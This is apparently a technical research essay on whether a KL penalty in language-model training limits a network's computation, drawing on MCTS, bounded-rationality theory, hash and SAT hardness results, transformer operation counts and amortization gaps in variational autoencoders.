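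A network may be unable to absorb some searches. The guarantee for the best-of-n method assumes that the network can represent the distribution of the winning responses. Huang and colleagues distinguish between drawing many responses, which a machine can do in parallel, and serial computation such as a chain of reasoning, where each step needs the result of the one before. They cite earlier work showing that a network can't absorb serial computation, and note that their method only has to absorb the parallel kind.

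### Search inside the network

The comparison so far assumes that the trained network doesn't search. Millidge is fairly confident that current networks don't. He points out that a forward pass has a fixed length and lacks the loops and branching that tree search needs, which would make it hard for a powerful search procedure to form there. But he allows that one could, and notes that language models can solve linear regression problems, possibly by running an iterative algorithm across their layers.

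Some of his readers thought he was still too confident. One argued that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires, and that the space of possible feed-forward networks is very large. They added that language models imitate human planning well enough to suggest that they do something close to search internally. Another replied that a network could have learned rules of thumb that produce goal-directed behaviour without searching for anything. Behaviour alone can't settle this, because both kinds of network could give the same answers.

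The KL penalty, however, doesn't depend on who is right. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers, all equally likely under the reference. One network has learned a rule that leads straight to the right answer, and another tests all 1,000 candidates within its layers. If both are always right, both have a KL of 6.91 nats and the same J. The internal search also has to fit within a forward pass, which uses the same number of operations at β = 1 as at β = 0.05. If networks do search internally, that is a reason to doubt that they are purely amortized, but the KL still doesn't measure how much they search.

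### Search on top of the network

Many systems combine the two approaches by searching among candidates that a trained network proposes. On the hard question, a network that is right half the time needs two draws on average to find a right answer, if something can check the draws. The combined system is always right. Its KL from the network is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and exp(0.69) is 2, the number of draws. Its KL from the original reference is 6.91 nats, which would correspond to 1,000 draws. The KL again matches the number of draws when it is measured from the network that supplies the candidates. Millidge and colleagues suggest saving further computation by searching only when the network's estimate is likely to be poor.

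AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games such as Go and chess, is the best-known system of this kind. Its network gives each possible move a probability, and the program then runs a set number of simulations that explore what could happen next. At each step, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the current estimate of how good the move is, π(a) is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that starts high for moves the network rates as likely and shrinks with each try. The share of tries that went to each move becomes the improved policy, and the network trains to reproduce it.

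*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that this hand-made rule approximately solves a KL-penalized problem. The shares of tries come close to the policy that maximizes expected Q minus λ · KL(network, policy), where

λ = c · √N / (number of moves + N).

With 18 possible moves and c = 1, the penalty weight λ is 0.104 after 50 simulations, 0.035 after 800 and 0.014 after 5,000. λ rises until there are as many simulations as moves and then falls, so further search makes the program's choice depend less on the network.

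This is close to what the theory of bounded rationality describes, because the engineers choose an amount of search and the penalty weight follows from it. When engineers train language models, they choose the penalty weight directly, and that choice doesn't determine an amount of computation. The match with the theory isn't exact, because the KL divergence is reversed. It is averaged over the network's move probabilities, so the penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a move that the network gives some probability, and the solution isn't the tilted optimum. The penalty weight also falls more slowly with the amount of search N, roughly as 1/√N. In Ortega and colleagues' simulation with a million options, the number of draws N grew in proportion to α, so the penalty weight fell as 1/N.

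The same paper tests a version that calculates the exact solution to the penalized problem instead of using the shares of tries. The baseline was a scaled-down MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that plans with a learned model of its environment. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the exact version did much better with 5 simulations per move, and the two were comparable from about 24 upwards. Most of the gain at 5 simulations came from giving the network a better target to learn from. The two agents searched equally and used the same formula for λ, so neither the amount of search nor λ determined how well they played.

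When the network learns to reproduce the search result, it becomes the reference for the next search. Each search can then stay close to its reference while the network gets further from where it started, and no single KL measures the total amount of search behind the network's moves.

Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, use the search result as the reference when training systems that control simulated robots. A planner samples many action sequences, weights them by the exponential of their estimated returns and refines its plan, while a network trains to earn reward with a KL penalty for departing from the planner's action distribution. Without the penalty, the network's objective doesn't include that distribution, and with a very heavy penalty the network copies it. Networks trained with intermediate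 penalties did better than those at either extreme and learned some tasks on which both extremes failed.

In the theory, the reference is what the agent does without deliberating, so a heavier penalty means less deliberation. But the reference in this system comes from a planner, so a heavier penalty moves the network closer to what a compute-intensive search would have chosen. Running the planner for every update would take too much computation, so Serra-Gomez and colleagues amortize this search too, by training another network to approximate it.

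## Does a small KL mean an easy computation?

A KL penalty could still limit a network's computation indirectly, if targets close to the reference were always easier to compute than distant ones. Braun, who developed the theory with Ortega, argues for something close to this in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (Gottwald and Braun, 2018). The paper uses the KL as a proxy for every kind of resource, on the grounds that any resource "must be monotone in processed information". On this view, an agent that moves further from its prior must use more of whatever it runs on, such as time, energy or samples.

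### Why more information might take more work

Gottwald and Braun (2019) make the fuller argument in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*. They treat a decision as a series of small steps that remove uncertainty. Each step moves a little probability from one option to another whose probability, relative to the prior, is already at least as high. On the hard question from the earlier examples, every transfer of probability from wrong answers to right ones is such a step.

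They define a cost function as any measure that is zero at the prior, rises with every step and stays the same when the options are relabeled. The KL meets these conditions, as do many other measures, including the chi-squared divergence.

They then hold the prior and the utility fixed and raise α, which is the same as lowering the penalty weight β. They prove that an agent can move from each tilted optimum to the next using only these steps, so every cost function rises along the way. The tilted optima are therefore stages of a single deliberation that the agent could stop at any point, and a heavier penalty corresponds to stopping sooner. On the hard question, the KL and the rejection sampler's average number of draws both rise as β falls, which is consistent with this result.

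The proof covers one reward and one prior at a time, but the 2018 claim is about information in general. This matters because for many pairs of distributions, no sequence of steps leads from either one to the other, and cost functions can rank the two differently. Suppose 5% of the reference's responses to the hard question begin with "Certainly". A policy that always begins this way has a KL of ln 20, or 3.00 nats, and a search needs 20 draws to produce one of its responses. The policy that is right half the time has a smaller KL, 2.76 nats, but a search needs 500 draws.

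Gottwald and Braun also acknowledge that the resources needed for a given reduction in uncertainty depend on the procedure. Finding one entry in a list of about a million takes half a million comparisons on average if the agent checks the entries in order. If the list is sorted, the agent can compare the target with the middle entry, discard half the list and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons. The KL is 20 bits in both cases. With either procedure, a longer list means a larger KL and more comparisons, but we can't infer from the KL which procedure the agent used.

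They suggest that the KL might be the part of the cost that no cleverer strategy can remove. For a large family of cost functions that includes the KL and chi-squared, splitting a decision into stages never raises the total and often lowers it. In the lock example, picking out the whole three-digit code at once has a chi-squared divergence of 999, while picking out the digits one by one has 9 for each digit, or 27 in all. The KL is 6.91 nats either way, and only multiples of the KL give the same total for every way of splitting a decision.

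If an agent can learn about the code only through yes-or-no answers, the KL does set a minimum on how many it needs. Singling out one code in 1,000 takes about 10 answers, and the KL is 10 bits. But this minimum is far below the 1,000 guesses that a lock without clicks requires, and an agent that already has the code in memory needs no answers.

### Equal KL, unequal work

The condition about relabeling is the one most likely to fail for a real computer. Under this condition, the amount of computation needed depends on how much probability moves, not on which answer receives it. We can test this with a reference that is uniform over 128-bit strings and three policies that each follow the reference half the time.

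In the other half of its responses, the fixed-string policy prints the same string for every prompt. The reversal policy finds a 128-bit string in the prompt and prints it backwards. The hash policy finds a hash in the prompt and prints the 128-bit string that produced it (the preimage). A hash is the output of a function designed to be quick to compute and infeasible to undo. If the hash is 256 bits long, practically every such hash has only one 128-bit preimage.

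For any prompt, each policy puts probability one half on a single string and spreads the rest over all the others. The KL from the reference is therefore

0.5 · log₂(0.5 · 2¹²⁸) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5) = 63.5 − 0.5 = 63 bits,

or about 43.7 nats. All three are also tilted optima for the same penalty weight, β = 0.0113, with a reward of 1 for the favoured string and 0 for anything else.

| Policy | KL from the reference | Average draws for a blind search | Best known method |
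|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | 63 bits | 2¹²⁷ | Copy a stored string |
| Reversal | 63 bits | 2¹²⁷ | Read the prompt backwards |
| Hash | 63 bits | 2¹²⁷ | Try candidates until one fits |

At a trillion candidates per second, 2¹²⁷ draws take about 5 billion billion years, while the other two policies take a fraction of a second. For any prompt, swapping the labels of two strings turns one policy into another, so every cost function that meets Gottwald and Braun's conditions gives all three the same value.

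A defender of the theory could object that the uniform reference is the wrong prior for the fixed-string policy. An agent that has memorized the string would print it without deliberating, so its prior should already put all its probability on that string. The KL would then be zero, which matches how little the agent computes.

That reply doesn't work for the reversal policy, whose answer depends on the prompt. Gottwald and Braun show that when the same prior is used in many situations, the best choice is the agent's average behaviour across them. If the strings behind the prompts are random, the reversal policy and the hash policy both print every string equally often on average, so the uniform distribution is already the best prior for both, and their KL remains 63 bits. The reply also doesn't apply to a KL penalty in training, because the developer chooses the reference and freezes it.

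Even a very small KL doesn't rule out a very hard computation. Suppose the hash policy prints the preimage once in 1,000 responses. Its KL from the reference is then 0.08 nats, less than a sixth of the KL at β = 0.2 on the hard question. But anyone who could run this policy could find a preimage by checking about 1,000 responses against the hash. No known program can find one in any feasible time.

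It is easy to approximate this policy, however, because the reference alone differs from it in about one response per 1,000. More generally, by Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two distributions give any event differ by at most √(KL/2), with the KL in nats. At 0.02 nats, the reference therefore gives every event a probability within 0.1 of the policy's. At 2 nats and above, the inequality guarantees nothing. A policy with a sufficiently small KL is therefore easy to approximate, but the approximation can leave out the rare, valuable answers that the reward was meant to encourage.

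### Targets that no fast model can match exactly

The hash example relies on nobody having found a way to undo good hash functions. A theorem by Kim and colleagues relies on a more general conjecture about two classes of problems, P and NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

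The theorem concerns autoregressive models, which write text token by token. Standard language models are autoregressive and take polynomial time per token. The theorem starts with such a model and a constraint that a program can check in polynomial time. The target is the original model conditioned on satisfying the constraint. Among all distributions that always satisfy the constraint, this one has the smallest KL from the original model. It is also the limit of the tilted optimum for a right-or-wrong reward as the KL penalty's weight goes to zero. Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, there are models and constraints for which no polynomial-time autoregressive model has exactly this distribution.

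The proof uses texts that consist of a logical formula over true-or-false variables, followed by a proposed assignment of values to those variables. The original model can write any formula followed by any assignment. The constraint accepts a text only if the assignment makes the formula true, so the target distribution contains only formulas that have a solution. Suppose that a fast autoregressive model has this distribution. To check whether a formula has a solution, we could multiply the probabilities the model gives to the formula's tokens. The product would be positive if there is a solution and zero if there isn't. This would solve the satisfiability problem (SAT) in polynomial time, and a polynomial-time method for SAT would give one for every problem in NP.

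The difficulty is that the model has to write the formula before the assignment, so it has to determine in advance whether any assignment will satisfy the formula. A program that rejects failed drafts doesn't have this problem, because it checks the formula and the assignment together.

The proof doesn't depend on the size of the KL. We can change the original model so that half the time it writes one trivial formula with a correct assignment, and otherwise behaves as before. At least half of its texts then satisfy the constraint, so the target's KL from the model is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The proof still applies, so no fast autoregressive model can match the target, even though a rejection sampler needs at most two draws on average.

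Keeping β above zero doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the model writes assignments at random, a correct one earns a reward of 1, and β is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. The tilt then doubles the weight of every correct text, so the probability that the tilted optimum writes a particular formula is proportional to

ref(formula) · (1 + f),

where f is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. Anyone with a fast model that matched this distribution exactly could compare a formula's probability with that of an unsolvable one and work out f. Counting solutions in this way is at least as hard as deciding whether there is one. Again, the rejection sampler needs no more than two draws on average.

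These results cover only exact matching, which limits what they show about trained networks. A model fails to match Kim and colleagues' target if it gives even a tiny probability to a single unsolvable formula. Ordinary networks fail in this way on every task, because their last step never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Kim and colleagues point out that approximation remains possible, and their own method depends on it.

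They also give a more everyday example of this difficulty. Suppose a developer wants a model's natural distribution over texts that don't contain the word "malaria". Deleting the word from the model's options at every token guarantees that it never appears, but doesn't produce that distribution. The desired distribution would also make sentences about mosquitoes spreading disease less likely from their first words, because such sentences tend to lead to "malaria". To match it, the model would have to estimate at every token how likely the rest of the text is to contain the word.

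Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, show that the same problem arises for constraints as simple as a fixed length. Their model writes m random bits that assign values to the m variables of a formula. It stops there if the assignment satisfies the formula and adds one more symbol if it doesn't, so a text has the shorter length only if it encodes a solution. The probability of the shorter length is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, so computing it exactly is as hard as counting the solutions.

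The KL of the conditioned model from the original is minus the logarithm of that probability, so in these cases computing it exactly is as hard as counting solutions. Estimating it is easy if solutions are common, since 10,000 draws give the probability to within about one percentage point. If solutions are rare, estimating it has the same problem as importance sampling.

Even exact matching is easy in some cases. Pachet and Roy mention constraints that fix the opening of the text, which a model can satisfy by starting from that opening. Constraints that a program can track with a fixed amount of memory are also manageable if the model needs to remember only a fixed amount about the past. Older models that predicted each word from the last few met this condition, but not all autoregressive models do.

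### Targets that resist approximation

Kim and colleagues credit earlier work for the idea behind their theorem. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) observed that standard models do only polynomial-time computation for each token, so they can't represent distributions whose next-token probabilities take more than polynomial time to compute. In *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, Du, Mei and Eisner (2023) describe a stronger consequence of that work. Some reward functions are quick to compute and short to write down, but the next-token probabilities that follow from them are NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even to approximate. A model that approximated them well would need more than polynomial time or more than polynomial storage.

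Approximation may not help in such cases, because the correct probability may be zero if a formula has no solution and positive if it has one. Even an estimate within a factor of ten would distinguish the two. A network could instead amortize the computation by storing a table of answers worked out during training, but for these problems the table grows faster than any power of the text's length.

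This result is about the worst case. A model could get the probabilities badly wrong after a few difficult formulas and still be close to the target on nearly all the texts the target produces. Du and colleagues also call these distributions artificial, but they tested a related case on small networks. They took 50 random formulas and trained networks to produce assignments with probability proportional to exp(−v/T), where v is the number of clauses (conditions in the formula) that an assignment violates and T is a constant. This distribution is the tilted optimum for a uniform reference, a reward of −v and a penalty weight of T.

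An ordinary three-layer network had an average prediction loss of 0.489 per token, and a five-layer one had 0.476. A network with three ordinary layers and one layer that reads sampled continuations also reached 0.476. The differences are small, but the extra computation brought the networks closer to unchanged targets. On some of their other tasks, Du and colleagues suspect that the design with sampled continuations benefited from the extra computation rather than from looking ahead.

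*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives an example of a distribution that is hard for an autoregressive model to approximate as a whole. Each sentence names a large number and then its two prime factors, which are random primes of equal length. A program can easily produce such sentences by picking the primes first and multiplying them. An autoregressive model has to write the product first and then factor it.

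Cao and Vempala assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can factor more than 1% of the products of two long random primes, a common kind of assumption in cryptography. Then, for long enough numbers, the output of any polynomial-time autoregressive model is at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the target, meaning that the probabilities of some event under the two distributions differ by at least 0.99. Here the event is that the factors are correct, which is always true of the target and almost never of the model. The argument doesn't establish how long the numbers have to be, and a network can learn to factor short ones.

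The order of the text also affects how much computation the model needs. If the sentences gave the two primes first and the product last, the model would only have to pick primes and multiply. Reordering the text in the same way under the target and a reference greatly changes the computation needed to write it from left to right, but it leaves the KL between the two distributions unchanged, because the KL depends only on the probabilities of whole texts.

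The same paper's main theorem is more favourable to trained networks. Cao and Vempala prove that training a network to predict the next token can produce a model whose output no tester of limited size can tell apart from the training data by looking at k tokens at a time. The network's number of units grows only polynomially with k. The two results are compatible because the bound on the network's running time grows faster than exponentially with k, and a tester would need a long stretch of text, and so a large k, to check the factors of a long number.

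### A ceiling without a floor

When checking the reward takes little computation, the coverage coefficient sets an upper limit on the computation needed to sample from a tilted optimum, because an agent that knows the highest possible reward can use rejection sampling.

The penalty weight β therefore limits how hard the sampling can be. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the coverage coefficient is at most exp(1/β), which is 2.7 draws at β = 1 and about 1,000 at β = 0.145. This bound holds for every such reward function, including those built from SAT and from hashes. The bounded-rationality reading is sound to this extent, since a heavy penalty does guarantee an easy computation for a system that can draw from the reference and check the reward each time it answers. The SAT examples show that the guarantee doesn't extend to a network that has to produce the target in one pass.

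The KL can't replace the coverage coefficient in this guarantee. For the hash policy that succeeds half the time, the search needs 2¹²⁷ draws. The exponential of the KL is only 2⁶³, and that many draws would take about 15 weeks at a trillion per second.

The coverage coefficient is also a minimum only for an agent that can do nothing except draw samples and check them. Huang and colleagues' lower bound on the number of training samples has a similar condition. The fixed-string and reversal policies have the same enormous coefficient as the hash policy, but they need almost no computation because a program can use the structure of the task. Whether such structure exists depends on how the reward relates to the prompt, which neither the KL nor the coverage coefficient measures. For good hash functions, cryptographers have spent decades looking for a shortcut that makes the search feasible and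 haven't found one, but nobody has proved that none exists.

Suppose a developer trains two identical networks, one on the reversal task and one on the hash task, with a penalty weight of 0.005 for both. This penalty is light enough that the tilted optimum is right almost every time, with a KL of 128 bits from the reference and a score of J = 0.56. A network of modest size can represent the reversal policy, so it can reach that score. On the hash task, there is no known way for a network of practical size to do noticeably better than the reference, whose KL and score are both zero. The two networks can therefore end up with KLs of 128 bits and nearly zero, even though they have the same penalty and do the same number of operations in each forward pass.

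## What does bound the computation inside a trained network?

A network's architecture and the length of the text it reads fix the number of operations in a forward pass, whatever the penalty weight β. A network's limits affect what it learns by keeping it some distance from the tilted optimum, but the KL penalty measures its distance from the reference.

### Counting the operations

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of nearly identical layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of d numbers, where d is the network's width. When the network processes a new token, each layer first runs an attention step. It multiplies the token's list by four d × d grids of weights, compares the result with each of the n tokens in the text so far, and adds up their contributions. This takes about 4d² + 2nd multiplications. A feed-forward step then expands the list to 4d numbers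 and shrinks it again, which takes another 8d². After the last layer, the network computes one score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. With L layers, the total per token is roughly

L · (12d² + 2nd) + d · V.

This assumes the program stores its results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. A network with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 50,000 does about 7.2 billion multiplications per token when the text is 2,000 tokens long, and about 33 billion when it is 100,000 tokens long.

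Designs vary. Some models use only a fixed share of their weights for each token, and others save work in the attention step. These choices change the constants in the formula, but β still doesn't appear in it. The reference normally has the same count as the policy, because training starts from a copy of the reference. (The number of tokens a model writes multiplies this count, and training can change that number.)

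Numerical precision, the number of bits that store each weight, also limits a network. Lower precision leaves the number of multiplications unchanged but makes each one less exact, and it reduces how much information the weights can store. The network above has about 6.4 billion weights in its layers, which hold about 100 billion bits at 16 bits each. If the network used all of those bits to memorize answers to the hash task, it could store roughly 800 million 128-bit strings, out of about 3 × 10³⁸ possible ones.

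### Distance from the reference and distance from the optimum

As shown earlier, any policy π has the score J(π) = β · [log Z − KL(π, π*)], where π* is the tilted optimum. The KL of π* from itself is zero, so J(π*) = β log Z. Subtracting one from the other gives

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π, π*).

The left side is the regret, which is how far the network's objective falls below the optimum. A network that lacks the capacity to reach the optimum has a positive KL(π, π*). The penalty uses a different quantity, KL(π, ref), which can be large or small when the regret is zero.

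This identity also appears in Bayesian inference, which updates a prior distribution on evidence to get a posterior distribution. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, argues that aligning a language model amounts to Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence. The tilted optimum π* is then the posterior, and KL(π, π*) measures the error of π as an approximation to it.

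Suppose a network trains on the hard question at β = 0.145, where the tilted optimum is right half the time, but the network can only reach 30%. The next table compares it with other policies, assuming each one changes only the overall chance of a right answer.

| Right answers | KL from the reference (nats) | KL from the tilted optimum (nats) | J | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the reference) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
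| 30% | 1.46 | 0.08 | 0.088 | 0.012 |
| 50% (the tilted optimum) | 2.76 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 70% | 4.22 | 0.08 | 0.088 | 0.012 |
| 100% | 6.91 | 0.69 | 0.000 | 0.100 |

The weak network falls 0.012 short of the optimal objective value, and its KL from the reference is about half that of the optimum. Its KL is lower because it did not learn the task well enough to reach the optimum, so the lower KL is not evidence that it saves computation.

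The KL from the reference can't distinguish the two cases. If the developer had set β to 0.165 instead, the tilted optimum would be right 30% of the time. A network that matched it would have the same output probabilities as the weak network, and so the same KL of 1.46 nats, but it would have no regret, because regret is measured against the optimum for the chosen β.

Measuring the regret directly is harder because it requires log Z. A developer could estimate Z by averaging exp(reward/β) over responses from the reference, but this takes thousands of samples on the hard question, as importance sampling does. Comparing two networks trained on the same objective is easier because Z cancels, so the network with the higher J is closer to the optimum.

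### When a weaker network moves further away

The weak network in the table stayed closer to the reference than the optimum did, but limited computation can also move a network further from the reference. Suppose a reference answers "yes" to half of all prompts with probability 0.9 and to the other half with probability 0.1, and the reward is zero for every answer. The tilted optimum is then the reference itself, so its KL is zero. A network too small to tell the two kinds of prompt apart does best by answering "yes" with probability 0.5 on every prompt, which gives it a KL of 0.51 nats.

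Rounding a model's weights has a similar effect. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated KLs from the probabilities that models give to 10,000 fixed texts. For 50 widely downloaded models, the median KL between the original and a version with its weights rounded to 8 bits was 0.44 bits per byte of text. Rounding to 4 bits gave 0.49. Across 66 pairs of a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, the median was 0.40. So rounding a network's weights changed its outputs about as much as fine-tuning typically did.

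These figures differ from the KL in a training penalty, which is averaged over the policy's own responses. The fine-tuned models also came from many kinds of training, and most of them may not have been trained with a KL penalty. But the comparison shows that lowering numerical precision can produce as large a KL as learning something new.

A theory of limited computation can keep the two quantities apart. Dasgupta's thesis, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, describes a reasoner that approximates a posterior by drawing N samples, and gives it the cost

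F(N) = KL(approximation, posterior) + C · N,

where C is the price of one sample. The KL measures only error, and computation has its own term. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between two hypotheses. One sample gives an expected error of 0.69 nats, two give 0.35 and three give 0.22. If a sample costs 0.2, the total is lowest at two samples. At a cost of 0.05, it is lowest at four. The KL-penalized training objective has no term like C · N.

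### Three sources of regret

A network can miss the tilted optimum for three reasons. Its expressiveness may be limited, so its outputs can't take the right form even for a single question. One set of weights has to serve every question, which produces the amortization gap. And training may end before it finds the best shared weights. The regret, averaged over questions, is the sum of the losses from these causes.

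Researchers have measured part of this split in variational autoencoders, pairs of networks that learn to generate data such as images. The decoder turns a short list of hidden numbers into an image. The encoder takes an image and outputs a probability distribution over the hidden numbers that could have produced it. The encoder's objective is KL-penalized with β = 1, where the reward is the log-probability the decoder gives the image and the reference is a fixed distribution over the hidden numbers. The tilted optimum of this objective is the exact posterior.

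Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, trained encoders that output a simple bell-shaped distribution for each image. For each of up to 1,000 training images, they then set aside the encoder's output and searched for the best distribution of the same kind for that image alone. The amortization gap is the difference between the encoder's distribution and this best one. The remaining difference, between the best one and the exact posterior, is the loss from limited expressiveness.

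| Images | Limited expressiveness (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified colour photographs (CIFAR) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap grew fastest as the images became harder. Widening the encoder from 200 to 500 units per layer reduced it to 1.11 on the digits and 3.09 on the clothing. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of encoder size, because the decoder trained alongside each encoder, so the target changed too.

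In a further experiment, Cremer and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the digits, froze the decoder and trained new encoders for it, so that every encoder had the same target and the same β. The new encoders had no hidden layers, which made them very weak. With a Gaussian output, an encoder was 45.13 nats from the exact posterior, and the amortization gap accounted for 43.22 of those. Adding trainable transformations to the output cut the total to 13.29 nats. Researchers usually add such transformations to make the output more expressive, but here most of the improvement came from a smaller amortization gap, because the extra weights gave the network more capacity to compute the posterior.

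Cremer and colleagues' split has only two parts, so their amortization gap includes any loss from training that stopped early or got stuck. Separating that loss from the loss due to the architecture would require the best possible weights for that architecture, and nobody knows how to find those for a large network.

In the hash task, almost all of the regret comes from having to answer every prompt with the same weights. Training a large network on a single hash with a known preimage would soon teach it to print that preimage, so expressiveness isn't the obstacle. But no known network of practical size outputs the correct preimage for every hash.

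More capacity doesn't always help on new data. Cremer and colleagues found that a larger encoder overfitted, learning details of its training images that didn't carry over to others. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) makes a related case for restricting capacity on purpose. An encoder with too little capacity widens the amortization gap on the training data, but an overly flexible one can hurt performance on new data. A developer may therefore choose a smaller network even when saving computation isn't a concern.

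### Which questions a limited network gets right

The regret is an average, and a limited network doesn't spread it evenly across questions. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, use this to explain why people give too little weight to prior probabilities in some studies and too little weight to new evidence in others. They propose that the brain has a learned mapping from questions to probability distributions, trained to be as accurate as possible on average. Because the mapping has limited resources, it should be more accurate on common questions than on rare ones. They report that changing the mix of questions people saw in an experiment controlled which of the two errors they made.

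A small calculation shows why the errors fall on rare questions. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 90% of prompts and "no" for the other 10%. The reference gives each answer half the time, a right answer has a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The tilted optimum is right 88% of the time on both kinds of prompt. A network that can't tell them apart has to use the same probability of "yes" for every prompt. The best value is 83%, which makes it right 83% of the time on the common prompts and 17% of the time on the rare ones.

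| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Right at the optimum | Right with the limited network | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is "yes" | 90% | 88% | 83% | 0.005 |
| Answer is "no" | 10% | 88% | 17% | 0.669 |

The limited network loses almost nothing on the common prompts and does worse than the reference on the rare ones. It gives the same answer to both kinds of prompt, so its KL from the reference is 0.24 nats on each, and the KL doesn't show where the network fails. Changing β wouldn't help the network tell the prompts apart.

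The theory is about people, and evidence that their errors depend on the mix of questions doesn't establish that language models' errors do too. But the arithmetic applies to any network trained to optimize an average over prompts, and developers choose the mix of training prompts separately from β.

### More computation under the same kind of penalty

If limited computation causes the amortization gap, a policy that computes more per decision should have a smaller gap. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) tested this on simulated robots that learn to walk, run or hop. The baseline was a standard method in which a network takes in the robot's state and outputs a distribution over actions in one pass. The alternative network takes in the state, a current guess at the distribution and the direction of change to the guess that would raise the objective,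 then outputs an improved guess. It does this five times for each action. Both networks had two layers of 256 units, and the alternative's computation grows in proportion to the number of repetitions.

The reference was uniform over all actions, so penalizing KL was equivalent to rewarding entropy. During training, the software adjusted the penalty weight to hold the entropy near a target that depended only on the robot's number of controls. This also held the KL near a fixed value, so the two methods had the same KL target, although one did about five times as much computation in its policy network.

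The iterative method matched or beat the baseline across the environments, with five training runs in each. To estimate the amortization gap, Marino and colleagues took the policy's output in 100 states and improved it with 100 further steps of optimization. The iterative method had a smaller gap on average. Training with more repetitions per action (they tried one, two and five) generally improved performance and narrowed the gap.

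However, the gaps were small compared with the objective. When Marino and colleagues gave the trained baseline 50 extra optimization steps for each action, it did not perform noticeably better. They conclude that more accurate optimization helps mainly during training, because it leads the robot to try better actions and so collect better data. Some of the iterative method's advantage also came from its ability to settle on different good actions in different runs. When the researchers gave the baseline a more flexible output distribution, it caught up on two of the three environments they tested. They also made the iterative method's estimates of future reward more pessimistic, to stop it from exploiting errors in them.

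The amortization gap in this experiment is a poor measure of how much computation would be useful, since closing it at the end of training gained almost nothing. But the experiment does separate the penalty from the computation, because the designers set the entropy target and the number of repetitions independently.

### What the outputs reveal about the inside

A defender of the bounded-rationality reading could argue that the KL penalty limits how far training changes a network's internal computation, rather than the amount of computation. Perhaps a network with a small KL from its reference does nearly the same internal computation as the reference.

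The size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to how much the network's function changes. If a developer swaps two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, every weight involved may change, but the network computes the same function and its KL from the original is zero. Kishino and colleagues measured weight distance and KL in Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout training. Late in pretraining, the squared distance between the weights at two snapshots grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps between them, while the KL grew much more slowly. For the largest model they studied, with 6.9 billion parameters, ten times as many steps multiplied the squared distance by about 8 and the KL by about 2.

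They also compared copies of a smaller Pythia model that started from different random weights. The KL between the finished copies was around 0.1 bits per byte, a quarter of the median between a fine-tuned model and its base, even though the fine-tuned models started from their base's weights. The two comparisons involve different models, so the ratio is only rough, but similar outputs clearly don't require similar weights.

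Two networks could still represent their inputs in similar ways even if their weights differ. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* for networks with the same kind of output layer as language models. Such a network turns its input into a vector, also has a vector for each possible output, and gives a high probability to an output whose vector points in a similar direction to the input's. If two of these networks have exactly the same output probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough, an invertible linear transformation (a combination of rotating, stretching and shearing) turns one network's input vectors into the other's.

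Nielsen and colleagues prove that the result fails when the probabilities are close but not equal. For example, two image classifiers can both label pictures correctly even though one has the vector for "cat" next to the vector for "dog" and the other has it next to the vector for "truck". Lengthening the output vectors makes both classifiers more confident, so the probabilities of all the wrong labels shrink towards zero, and so does the KL between the classifiers. The input vectors don't change, and no linear transformation maps one arrangement onto the other. So no KL above zero is small enough to guarantee that two networks have similar representations.

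This theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not that training with a KL penalty produces them. The researchers found something similar in practice, as some classifiers trained on the same small photographs performed about equally well but had quite different representations. In tests on artificial data, wider networks tended to have more similar representations. A fine-tuned model is a special case because it starts with the reference's representations and may keep most of them. If it does, the shared starting point would explain the similarity at least as well as the KL. Neither study traces which internal mechanisms fine-tuning alters.

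Kishino and colleagues also read out a prediction after each layer, as though the network ended there. Across 50 models, the KL between the predictions at neighbouring layers had a median of 3.0 bits per byte and a standard deviation of 13. Noisy readings from early layers account for some of the spread. But every layer in a standard transformer does the same number of multiplications, so the same amount of arithmetic can change the predictions by very different amounts.

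## Can the penalty restrain how long a model reasons?

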